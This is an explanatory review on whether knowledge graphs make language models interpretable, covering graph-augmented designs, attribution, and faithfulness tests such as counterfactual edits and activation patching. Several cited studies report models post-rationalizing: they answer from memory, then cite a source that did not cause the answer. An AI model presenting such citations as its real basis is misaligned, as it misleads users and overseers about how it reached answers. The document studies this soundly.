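# Do knowledge graphs make language models more interpretable, or only more factually grounded?

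## What is a knowledge graph, and how is one joined to a language model?

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Search engines, online shops and banks keep their own graphs, and volunteers maintain large public ones such as Wikidata. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text, and it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. The model is fluent in language, which a graph is not, but it holds its facts in a form nobody can read directly. A graph's facts are explicit, and both people and programs can read them. *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) argues for joining the two because the graph would make the model's answers more accurate and the model itself easier to interpret. The first benefit does not guarantee the second, since an answer can be correct and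 agree with the graph while the process that produced it stays hidden.

### What a language model does when it answers

A language model receives a text, the prompt, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, write this as a product. For a prompt C and an answer y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

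P(y | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | C, y₁) × P(y₃ | C, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model answers. So a fact can ordinarily reach the answer through the weights or through the prompt.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, without being given any facts. Researchers test it with closed-book questions, which give the model only the question. For example, Claude, Anthropic's model, can answer "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" from its weights, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Early results of this sort led some researchers to propose that language models might replace databases of facts, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). But recall depends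 on the size of the model and how often a fact appeared in training, so models tend not to recall rare facts. *Co-LMLM* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to move facts out of the weights.

A model that fails to recall a fact may still have it stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall, not storage, as the main bottleneck for the most advanced models. Their weights often encode the fact, but the question as worded fails to elicit it. So if a model's answers improve when someone adds a graph, the graph may have either supplied a fact the model lacked or helped it recall one it already had.

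We also can't tell from a model's weights where a recalled fact came from. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and linguistic patterns as spread together across billions of opaque parameters. No single part of the network stores the facts about Warsaw, and nothing in it links those facts to the web page that mentioned the city.

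Another approach starts from the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool built largely at the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from an open model and searches that model's training text, some 4.6 trillion tokens in one case, for passages that match it word for word. This requires the complete training data, which many developers do not release. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, also warn against treating a matching passage as a cause of the answer or a citation for it. Attribution methods go further and estimate which training examples influenced an answer. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes a check by retraining, which shows that removing the examples they pick does change a model's factual predictions. These methods can therefore recover some information about an answer's source, but only as an estimate made from outside the weights. Gu, Jedidi and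 Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, still call it an open question how and where models acquire what they know.

### Triples, paths and subgraphs

The phrase "knowledge graph" dates back to at least 1972, but its current popularity began when Google announced one in 2012. Definitions vary. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it broadly as a graph of data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real ...", whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Practitioners interviewed for *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) also emphasized that both people and machines can understand what the data mean.

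One fact in the graph is a triple, written as subject, relation, object. Two triples make a very small graph:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, located in, Poland)

The question "In which country is the city where Marie Curie was born?" takes two triples to answer, one linking Marie Curie to Warsaw and one linking Warsaw to Poland. Together they form a path, a chain of triples that leads from an entity in the question to an answer. Each triple is one hop, so this is a two-hop question.

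Real graphs are far too large to give a language model whole. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (Agarwal, Ge and colleagues, 2020) used an English Wikidata graph with about 45 million triples. Most systems therefore select a subgraph, the part of the graph that seems relevant to one question. A good subgraph for the Curie question contains both triples, though it may also include unneeded neighbours, such as Curie's field of work. A poor one may leave out the second hop.

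A triple can be readable but incomplete. The triple that places Warsaw in Poland has no date, yet in 1867, when Curie was born, the city belonged to the Russian Empire. Hogan and colleagues treat such information as context, the setting in which a statement holds, which a graph can record but need not. Missing facts are harder to notice, because the graph has no edge for them.

### Five ways of joining a graph to a model

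A graph-augmented model is a language model that uses a knowledge graph in training, inside its network, in its prompt or through tools. These designs differ in how deeply the graph enters the model's computation. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch*, ranks three depths. The shallowest designs paste triples into the prompt, the next align graph vectors with the model's own, and the deepest build the graph into attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs tokens against one another. The full range extends from pretraining, which can encode facts in the model's weights, to systems in which a database produces the answer and the graph stays entirely outside the network.

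**Pretraining on graph facts.** The simplest method turns triples into sentences for the model to train on. Agarwal and colleagues converted all of English Wikidata into about 18 million sentences, so that (Michelle Obama, height, +71 inch) became "Michelle Obama is 71 inches tall." They tested the sentences as text for a model to retrieve, but designed the method for training corpora generally. The conversion can introduce errors. Given only the dates of birth and death of the wrestler Neff Maiava, an early version of their text generator described him as an Albanian actor, so the team added further training and a filter to suppress such inventions. Other methods change the training task. ERNIE, one of the systems Pan and colleagues describe, learns to match words in a sentence to entities in a graph.

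This training produces an ordinary language model with different weights. The training sentences may still be stored somewhere, but no individual answer is linked to a particular one. A user who asks about Curie gets "Poland" with no triple attached, because the graph has become parametric knowledge, stored in the model's weights.

**A graph encoder.** Here a second network turns the subgraph into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the language model takes these in alongside the vectors for words. The encoder is usually a graph neural network. Every entity starts with a vector, and in each round it gathers its neighbours' vectors and updates its own. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks*, give a plain form of the update for an entity v:

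new h(v) = σ(W · Σ h(u) + b)

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The matrix W and the offset b are learned in training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If information flows both ways along each edge, one round adds information from Warsaw's vector to Marie Curie's, and a second round adds information from Poland's. This basic form ignores the names of the relations, so many systems use variants that encode them.

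Graph vectors and word vectors occupy different spaces, so a trained projection has to translate between them (*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, 2026). In G-Retriever, described in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026), the encoder and projection compress the subgraph into a "graph token", which goes before the written-out triples and the question. Training updates the encoder and projection but not the language model's weights. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) instead gives the language model vectors for all the entities in the subgraph and has it choose among candidate answers.

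The model answers in words, but people cannot read the vectors it was given, so nobody can inspect a graph token and find Warsaw in it. Some encoders give each neighbour a numerical weight, and their designers can display the edges with the largest weights as a highlighted path. A test is needed to determine whether that path is a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what caused the answer.

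**Triples in the prompt.** Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches outside material and places it in the prompt before the model answers. GraphRAG fetches that material from a graph. Microsoft Research released a system called GraphRAG in 2024, but researchers use the term for any RAG system that fetches from a graph.

*Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version built on a graph of 3.4 million concepts. The system first runs a similarity search to find passages relevant to the question. It uses these passages to choose starting points in the graph, follows relations outward to collect a subgraph, and writes the subgraph's triples into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Retrieval can also follow a plan. Reasoning on Graphs, for instance, trains the model to propose a chain of relations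 ("born in", then "located in") before it fetches matching paths.

For the Curie question, the model would receive the two triples as text, followed by the question, and would generate "Poland" one token at a time. Its weights stay the same, and only C in the formula changes. The prompt is a record that anyone can save and read. A reader can check that the two triples support "Poland", which makes the answer grounded, but cannot tell from the prompt whether the model used them. Klila and colleagues say the response draws on both the supplied context and the model's prior knowledge, and the model probably already knew that Warsaw is in Poland.

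An **agent** is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, in this case to look things up in the graph. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to make a very simple call. Partway through a sentence, the model produces a special marker and then a query made of an entity and a relation, such as Marie Curie and "born in". A program fetches the matching value from a store of triples and adds it to the text, and the model continues writing. The program accepts near matches, so the value can come from an entry slightly different from the one requested.

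A walking agent repeats the lookup, using the result of each step to choose the next. Starting at Marie Curie, it lists the available relations, picks "born in" and receives Warsaw. It then lists Warsaw's relations, picks "located in", receives Poland, and writes its answer. Think-on-Graph works roughly this way. The process leaves a log of every call and every returned triple, including dead ends. This log is a fuller record than a prompt because it includes the model's queries as well as the results. But the same opaque network chose the steps and wrote the answer, and the basic design does not ensure that the answer follows from the log.

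**A query executed on the graph.** In this arrangement the language model only translates. It receives the question and writes a formal query, and a database runs the query and returns the answer. ChatKBQA, another system in Pan and colleagues' survey, fine-tunes a model to write such queries. In simplified notation, the one for Curie would be:

find ?country where (Marie Curie, born in, ?city) and (?city, located in, ?country)

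The database matches ?city to Warsaw and ?country to Poland, and returns Poland. If the second triple were missing, it would return nothing, even if the model could have given the right answer without the graph. The reader can inspect the query and the triples that satisfied it, and can rerun the query on the same graph to get the same result. This doesn't explain why the model translated the English as it did, but it lets the reader spot a mistranslation. For example, if the query mistakenly used "died in", it would return France on a larger graph, and the reader could see the wrong relation in the query.

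### How researchers score the answers

Two scores recur in this field. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's top answer is correct. F1 is more useful when a question has several right answers. It combines precision, the share of the returned answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the system returned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

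Seven countries border Poland. If a system asked to name them lists four countries, three of them correct, its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/7, and its F1 is about 0.55. If the first country on its list is correct, that also counts as a hit. Some researchers instead use exact match, which Gu and colleagues compute by checking whether any reference answer appears exactly in the model's output. All of these scores depend only on whether the answers match a reference list, so a correct answer scores the same whether it came from the graph's triples or the model's weights.

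## What is the difference between tracing an answer to its sources and explaining how it was reached?

Tracing an answer means following it back to facts that support it. Explaining how a model reached the answer means identifying what caused the model to give it. People easily confuse the two because a good trace, such as the path from Marie Curie to Poland, reads like a chain of reasoning. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which point to sources that support an output, from contributive attributions, which point to sources that influenced it. The paper mainly considers influence from training data, but the distinction applies equally to triples in a prompt.

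### Four properties of one answer

Suppose a model receives the two Curie triples, answers "Poland" and cites both of them. Four separate things may be right about this response:

- The answer is true, because Warsaw is in Poland.
- The answer is grounded, because the two triples together support it.
- The citations are valid, because both triples are in the model's graph, and a reader can trace the answer back to them.
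- The explanation is faithful, because the triples caused the model to answer "Poland".

A reader with an atlas and a copy of the graph can check the answer's truth, grounding and citations, but not its faithfulness. The model may have recalled "Poland" from its weights and then cited the path because it fit, and the response would look the same as if the model had used the path to reach the answer. The answer would still be true and grounded, with valid citations, but the path would not explain how the model reached it.

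The other properties can also occur separately. If the graph wrongly placed Warsaw in Lithuania, the answer "Lithuania" would be grounded but false. If the subgraph lacked the second hop, "Poland" would be true but not grounded. A model could also cite a triple about Curie's field of work, which would be a valid citation in that the triple exists, but would not support the answer.

### Convincing explanations and correct citations

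Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its output.

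A path through a graph is almost bound to seem plausible because it is a good argument for the answer, so it is easy to accept as an account of the computation too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because of its design. They point to attention weights, which some researchers treated as built-in explanations until others cast doubt on them. Since every explanation simplifies the computation and so will misdescribe some cases, they propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than requiring it to be perfectly faithful.

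Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. They use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

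Their experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered real search questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase isn't evidence, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored it. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

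Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one condition, the model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited every one of those passages before the planting, so this rate is not evidence that the planting caused the citations. For relevant, previously uncited passages, planting four words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 2.9% on a web-based one. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. These rates may differ from the 57% because the model, phrases and scoring rules were different, so neither result is a general rate.

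In one example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. This shows that matching words can determine a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the answer from the Ledger article, which was still in the prompt, and then cited the wrong passage. Triples may be especially prone to being cited because of matching words, since a triple that ends in "Poland" obviously matches the answer "Poland".

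### Moving Marie Curie's birthplace to Vienna

To find out where an answer came from, the graph and the model's memory have to disagree. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built a dataset of 99,094 questions on this principle by swapping names in the supporting text. The same can be done to the Curie graph by replacing its two triples with these:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Vienna)
- (Vienna, located in, Austria)

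The first triple is false, but the altered graph supports only "Austria". A system's answer would depend on how its designers connected the graph to the model.

| Design | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on graph facts | Poland | Editing the graph does not change the weights |
| Graph encoder | Austria or Poland | The vectors change, but the model may still rely on recall |
| Triples in the prompt | Austria, Poland, or both with an objection | The prompt and the weights disagree |
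| Agent | Austria or Poland | The log shows Vienna and Austria, but the model writes the final answer |
| Query executed on the graph | Austria, if the query is right | The database has no other source of facts |

Retraining the first kind of model on the new graph might not produce "Austria" either, because the altered sentence would compete with all the other training text about Curie. Raman and colleagues (2020) tested graph encoders with altered graphs.

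Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often each outcome occurs for material in the prompt, using text passages instead of triples. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify repeated the original value, so the models usually followed the text. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. They did not test anything larger, so the rate for today's leading models is unknown.

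The models cited sources for recalled claims about as often as for their other claims. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of recalled claims carried a citation. Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, in which a second model checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it separated recalled claims from the rest no better than chance. The checker was partly at fault, because the edited passages no longer contained the recalled values, which a good checker should have detected. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker would fail to identify recalled claims, because the passage does support the recalled answer.

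In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model instead gave both the value in the passage and the one it had memorized, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. For Curie, the answer would be that the graph lists Austria as her birthplace but she was born in Warsaw. A user would probably prefer this to either value alone, and it also shows where each value came from.

Even a plain "Austria" would show only that the triples influenced the answer, not that the model followed the path from Curie to Vienna to Austria. Austria is the only country in the altered subgraph, so a model could give that answer just by looking for a country. Putting (Warsaw, located in, Poland) back into the prompt would make that shortcut less reliable.

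### Four tests of faithfulness

The simplest test is to remove the cited facts and see whether the answer changes. This is a test of necessity. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight their evidence, call the resulting score comprehensiveness. They pair it with a test of sufficiency, which keeps the cited facts and removes everything else. With p for the probability that the model gives to its original answer, the two scores are:

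comprehensiveness = p(with all facts) − p(without the cited facts)

sufficiency = p(with all facts) − p(with only the cited facts)

If the cited facts drove the answer, the first score should be high and the second close to zero. Suppose the probability of "Poland" is 0.95 with the whole subgraph and 0.90 without the two cited triples. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.05, but the model may still have used those triples. The subgraph may also have contained (Marie Curie, country of birth, Poland), which would make them redundant. Or the model may have used the triples when they were present and relied on what it learned in training when they were removed. A large drop is more informative because it shows that the cited facts mattered, but it doesn't show how the model combined them.

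Abbas and colleagues found that deleting passages is a weak guide to where a claim came from. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of recalled claims from the others. They suggest this is because deletion takes support away from every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between two.

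A sufficiency test has a different weakness. If the model still answers "Poland" when given only the two cited triples, they may have been enough, or the model may not have needed any. The test therefore needs a comparison with a prompt that contains no triples. Even that comparison can mislead, because a model that can answer from memory doesn't necessarily do so when given a source. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 claims it could produce with no passages.

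The Vienna example is a counterfactual test, which changes a fact instead of deleting it. Such a test gives the clearest evidence available from inputs and outputs alone, but the edit has to be complete. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the original date there, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of recall. A graph can leak the original answer in a similar way, for example through a triple giving Curie's nationality. The size of the change also matters. When they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may therefore use a plausible fact and reject an implausible one, so answering "Poland" on the Vienna graph would not prove that it had ignored the triples in the original graph.

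Researchers can also edit the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates stepwise reasoning, in which the answer depends on the written step before it, from skip-step reasoning, in which the answer depends only on the original question. If someone changes "Warsaw" to "Vienna" in the written step "Curie was born in Warsaw", a stepwise reasoner answers "Austria" and a skip-step reasoner answers "Poland". Checking only that the steps and the answer are consistent does not distinguish the two.

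In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) made this kind of edit to the reasoning of a GPT-4o-based agent, reversing the first step and letting the agent continue. In 77% of 30 audited traces, the final answer stayed practically the same. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning theatre, but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. A careful reasoner would do the same, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the original steps had no effect on the answer. The audit was also small, and its set-up describes 500 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 30 traces.

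The remaining test is to change a network's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a working run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it.

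van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B. In their example the model reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and must name Uganda's capital, with a citation if the document helped. In a second run the document is irrelevant. The decision to cite depended heavily on a match between the entity in the document and the same entity in the question. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. By contrast, the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

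Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the components involved in citing by a factor of 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. If researchers can switch a citation on without changing the answer, the citation is poor evidence of how the model got the answer. They suggest that citing may run in parallel to answering, but they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes could still overlap. They studied one fairly small model, mostly with a single document, and patching identifies components but not the routes between them.

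All four tests are indirect, and they can disagree. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Results can also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces and found that overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points and that the ranking of models could reverse.

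### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

Papers on graphs and retrieval use the word "faithfulness" for at least three different properties, so a high score needs a second look.

An answer is often called faithful if the supplied context supports it. *Ragas* (2023), a set of automatic measures for RAG systems, requires that the answer's claims can be inferred from the context. Other tools only check whether the answer contradicts the context. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.978 for a model that received no context, higher than for any of the retrieval systems it tested. The answers had no context to contradict, and the study calls the score an artifact.

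In work on graphs, "faithful" can also mean that the cited triples exist. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) restrict a model's output as it writes, so that it can produce only paths found in the graph. They describe the result as faithful reasoning with zero hallucination. The restriction guarantees valid citations, but a second, general-purpose model then reads several of these paths and writes the final answer without that restriction. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) reports a related measure, the share of relations in a benchmark's reference path that also appear in the system's path. A model can match the reference path perfectly even if it recalled the answer from memory instead of deriving it from the path.

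Only the third meaning, that of Jacovi and Goldberg, concerns the computation. Some measures are harder to classify, such as the one in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A judge model checks whether a written trace follows its own plan, stays within its cited documents, and leads to its answer, and whether those documents support its claims. Training against these checks raised the faithfulness score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58% to 84% on one set of multi-hop questions. The traces became more consistent and better grounded, but the judge model assessed only text, so the score cannot establish that the traces caused the answers. It is clearer to call answers grounded and citations valid, and to reserve "faithful" for explanations that reflect the computation.

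### When checking the answer is enough

Many users don't need a faithful explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether Curie's birthplace is in Poland can confirm it by reading the two triples, whether or not the model used them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation helps people making decisions with AI advice to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's example, finding a route through a maze is slow, but anyone can quickly check a route that a machine has drawn, however the machine found it.

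They support this with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification and there was no such gain. The remaining three were ambiguous. Because they sorted the comparisons themselves, after the results were known, the pattern is only suggestive. One of the five successes involved answering factual questions from Wikipedia, which is close to what a graph path offers.

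Such checks have limits even for an auditor. A path can confirm an answer but can't show that it is complete. If a system lists three countries that border Poland and gives a triple for each, every triple may be correct even though four countries are missing. Checking also assumes that the graph is correct, and it takes time. Van Dort and Heuss point out that the people who rely most on AI for information may be the least able to check its sources. For someone who never opens the source, a citation is only a reason to trust the answer.

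The weaker standard is not enough when someone needs to predict or change what the model will do. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging and with judging whether a model will handle new cases. Suppose a hospital finds a wrong drug dose in its graph and corrects the triple. The model's answers should change if it had been reading the dose from the graph. But if it had been recalling the same wrong dose from its weights and citing the triple afterwards, it may keep giving that dose, and nobody could have told from the old citations which it was doing.

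## Who says that graphs make language models interpretable, and what evidence do they offer?

Surveys have said since at least 2023 that graphs make language models interpretable, and the designers of individual systems often repeat the claim, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. The papers on two of the best-known systems, Reasoning on Graphs and Think-on-Graph, offer mainly accuracy scores and a few worked examples as evidence.

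### What proponents mean by interpretability

Pan and colleagues set a high standard for interpretability, which they define as understanding and explaining a model's "inner workings and decision-making processes". They want it for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and legal judgment. They think asking the model to explain itself is not enough, because its explanation may also contain hallucinations.

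People who say that graphs make language models interpretable describe several different uses of a graph. One is to test what a model knows. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, turns triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Obama's profession is ___", and checks whether the model fills it correctly. The score depends partly on wording, since "Obama worked as a ___" may be easier for the model to complete. Researchers also use facts from graphs in experiments on the network itself, for example to look for "knowledge neurons", whose activity correlates with the expression of a particular fact. They then suppress or amplify these neurons to see what happens. Both the tests and the neuron experiments concern a model's inner workings, but they use the graph as a research tool, and the model that answers users' questions need not be connected to one.

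Pan and colleagues discuss graph-augmented models only when they turn to systems such as KagNet and QA-GNN, which tie each answer to part of a graph. They say that the extracted graph structure can then explain the model's reasoning process. In the same passage, they make the weaker claim that graphs "can provide good interpretability for the reasoning results". A subgraph that supports a result makes the answer traceable, but it would meet their own definition of interpretability only if it also reflected what the model did to reach that answer.

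Later surveys tend to repeat the conclusion but leave out the definition. In *Graph Machine Learning in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) begin with the problem that it is hard to understand how a model arrives at a response. They say that supplying graph facts while the model answers can make its outputs more transparent and explainable. They then list ways to supply the facts, but present no tests of whether anyone understands the outputs better.

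Škrlj, Koloski and colleagues (2025) write in *From Symbolic to Neural and Back* that graphs improve interpretability by offering "traceable reasoning paths". A few pages later, their list of open problems includes how to make reasoning paths transparent and traceable when they span both the graph and the language model. The two statements are compatible if the first is only about the part of the reasoning that takes place in the graph. But that part was already readable, and the doubt was about whether graphs make the model's part readable too.

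In *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that users can understand how their model generates its outputs. They trained a network to select relevant triples from a graph or table. Templates turn the triples into sentences, and a language model writes the final text, such as a summary of a basketball game. Users can see which triples the selector chose, but the selector is itself a neural network, so they can't see why it chose them or what the language model did with them afterwards. Liu and colleagues also report that the selector picks the right triples more often than earlier systems did, but they don't show by this that users understand the model.

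### Reasoning on Graphs: planning a path before answering

The full title of the paper by Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, promises reasoning that is both "faithful and interpretable". Two of its authors, Linhao Luo and Shirui Pan, also worked on the 2023 roadmap. Their system, RoG, uses a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for the purpose. It answers a question in three steps:

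1. **Planning.** The model reads the question and proposes three relation paths, which are sequences of relations with no entities filled in. For the Curie question, one might be "born in, located in".
2. **Retrieval.** An ordinary search program starts at Marie Curie in the graph and collects every path that follows those relations.
3. **Reasoning.** The model reads the question together with the retrieved paths and writes an answer. An alternative prompt asks it to explain the answer as well.

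Luo and colleagues write the probability of an answer a, given a question q and a graph G, as a sum over possible plans z:

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) × P(z | q)

The last factor is the probability that the model proposes plan z, and the other is the probability that it gives answer a given what the plan retrieved. People can read RoG's plan, but they can't see how the model produced it or how it got from the retrieved material to the answer, because both probabilities come from the same fine-tuned network.

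"Reasoning on Graphs" (RoG) trains its planner to propose the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in each question and the known answer. It calls a plan "faithful" if the graph contains a matching path. A faithful plan may still not suit the question, and a short path can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. If the question is which country Curie was born in, a triple giving her nationality as Polish would lead to Poland in one hop without using her birthplace. Some of RoG's plans are plainly wrong. For a question about where Edgar Allan Poe died, its third plan was to look up where he was born, and the model then had to disregard whatever that plan retrieved.

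The accuracy results were the best published at the time on most measures. The two benchmarks, WebQSP and CWQ, consist of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. WebQSP questions take up to two hops and CWQ questions take up to four. The scores below are Hits@1.

| Set-up, all with Llama 2 (7B) | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no graph | 64.4% | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the benchmarks' training questions, no graph | 73.9% | 53.5% |
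| RoG | 85.7% | 62.6% |

Fine-tuning without the graph closed almost half of the gap on WebQSP and about two-thirds of it on CWQ. The graph added about 12 more points on WebQSP and 9 on CWQ. Llama 2 is now an old model, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest.

The paper offers one measurement and some examples as evidence of interpretability. The measurement is the share of correct answers that appear somewhere in the retrieved paths. It rises as the model proposes more plans, which Luo and colleagues take to show that the plans are faithful. The plans do lead to the answers, but the measurement would be the same if the model ignored every path. Nobody outside the team judged the examples, and according to the paper's ethics statement, the work involved no human subjects.

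In one example, the question is which stadium is home to the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series, the St. Louis Cardinals. ChatGPT, without a graph, answered Sportsman's Park, where the team played in 1946, but the benchmark's answer is Busch Stadium. RoG retrieved two paths that run from the World Series to the Cardinals to a stadium through the same relations. The first ends at Busch Stadium and the second at Roger Dean Stadium, where the team holds its spring training. RoG answered "Busch Stadium" and gave the first path as its reason. That path supports the answer, but the second supports Roger Dean Stadium just as well, so the path can't explain why the model chose Busch. The model may have already learned which stadium was the main one, or it may have taken the first path on the list.

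The appendix has three more examples under the heading of faithful and interpretable reasoning, and two of them contain bad arguments. RoG correctly put Louisiana in the Central Time Zone, but its explanation was that Louisiana lies within Alexandria, which lies within the United States, which is in the Central Time Zone. Alexandria is a city in Louisiana, and the United States has several time zones. The other question was which of Walt Disney's children died of lung cancer. RoG correctly named Sharon Mae Disney, on the grounds that she and Walt Disney both died of it. It didn't mention that she was his child, although one of the triples in the prompt linked them as parent and child. Writing out the arguments helps a reader see that they fail, but the reader still doesn't know where the correct answers came from.

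How RoG learned to explain its answers may be part of the reason. Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,000 training questions with the paths and correct answers, had it write explanations, and trained RoG on them. RoG therefore learned from a different model's justifications of answers that model had been given. This is a sensible way to teach a model to write plausible explanations, but it doesn't reward RoG for explanations that match its own computation.

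The paper's best evidence that the paths matter comes from its accuracy results. Replacing the planned paths with random ones cut F1 on WebQSP from 70.8 to 35.2, well below the 49.7 that the model scored with no paths. A model that ignored its paths and answered from memory would not have lost accuracy this way. On CWQ, F1 was 37.6 with random paths, slightly better than the 33.8 with none but far below the 56.2 with planned ones. So the content of the paths does influence the answers on average, but an average over a test set can't establish that the path displayed beside any particular answer produced it.

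### Think-on-Graph: letting the model search

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, left the model's weights alone and gave it more to do during the search. RoG plans a whole path before it looks at the graph, whereas Think-on-Graph (ToG) chooses one hop at a time. It uses beam search, a method that keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial paths at every step and drops the rest. By default ToG keeps three paths and goes up to three hops deep:

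1. The model picks out the entities in the question, such as Marie Curie.
2. A program lists the relations attached to those entities. The model scores them and keeps the best three.
3. The program fetches the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps the best three paths.
4. The model decides whether these paths contain enough information. If they do, it writes the answer. If not, the search returns to step 2 from the new entities.
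5. If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough, the model answers from its own knowledge alone.

With N paths and D hops, this takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model. Each hop needs up to N calls to prune relations, N to prune entities and one to decide whether to stop, and the final answer takes one more. With three paths and three hops, the maximum is 22 calls, though the average was about 14 on CWQ and 11 on WebQSP. Each call is a judgment by the language model, so the record of a search includes the options it kept or dropped and their numerical scores, but not what produced the scores.

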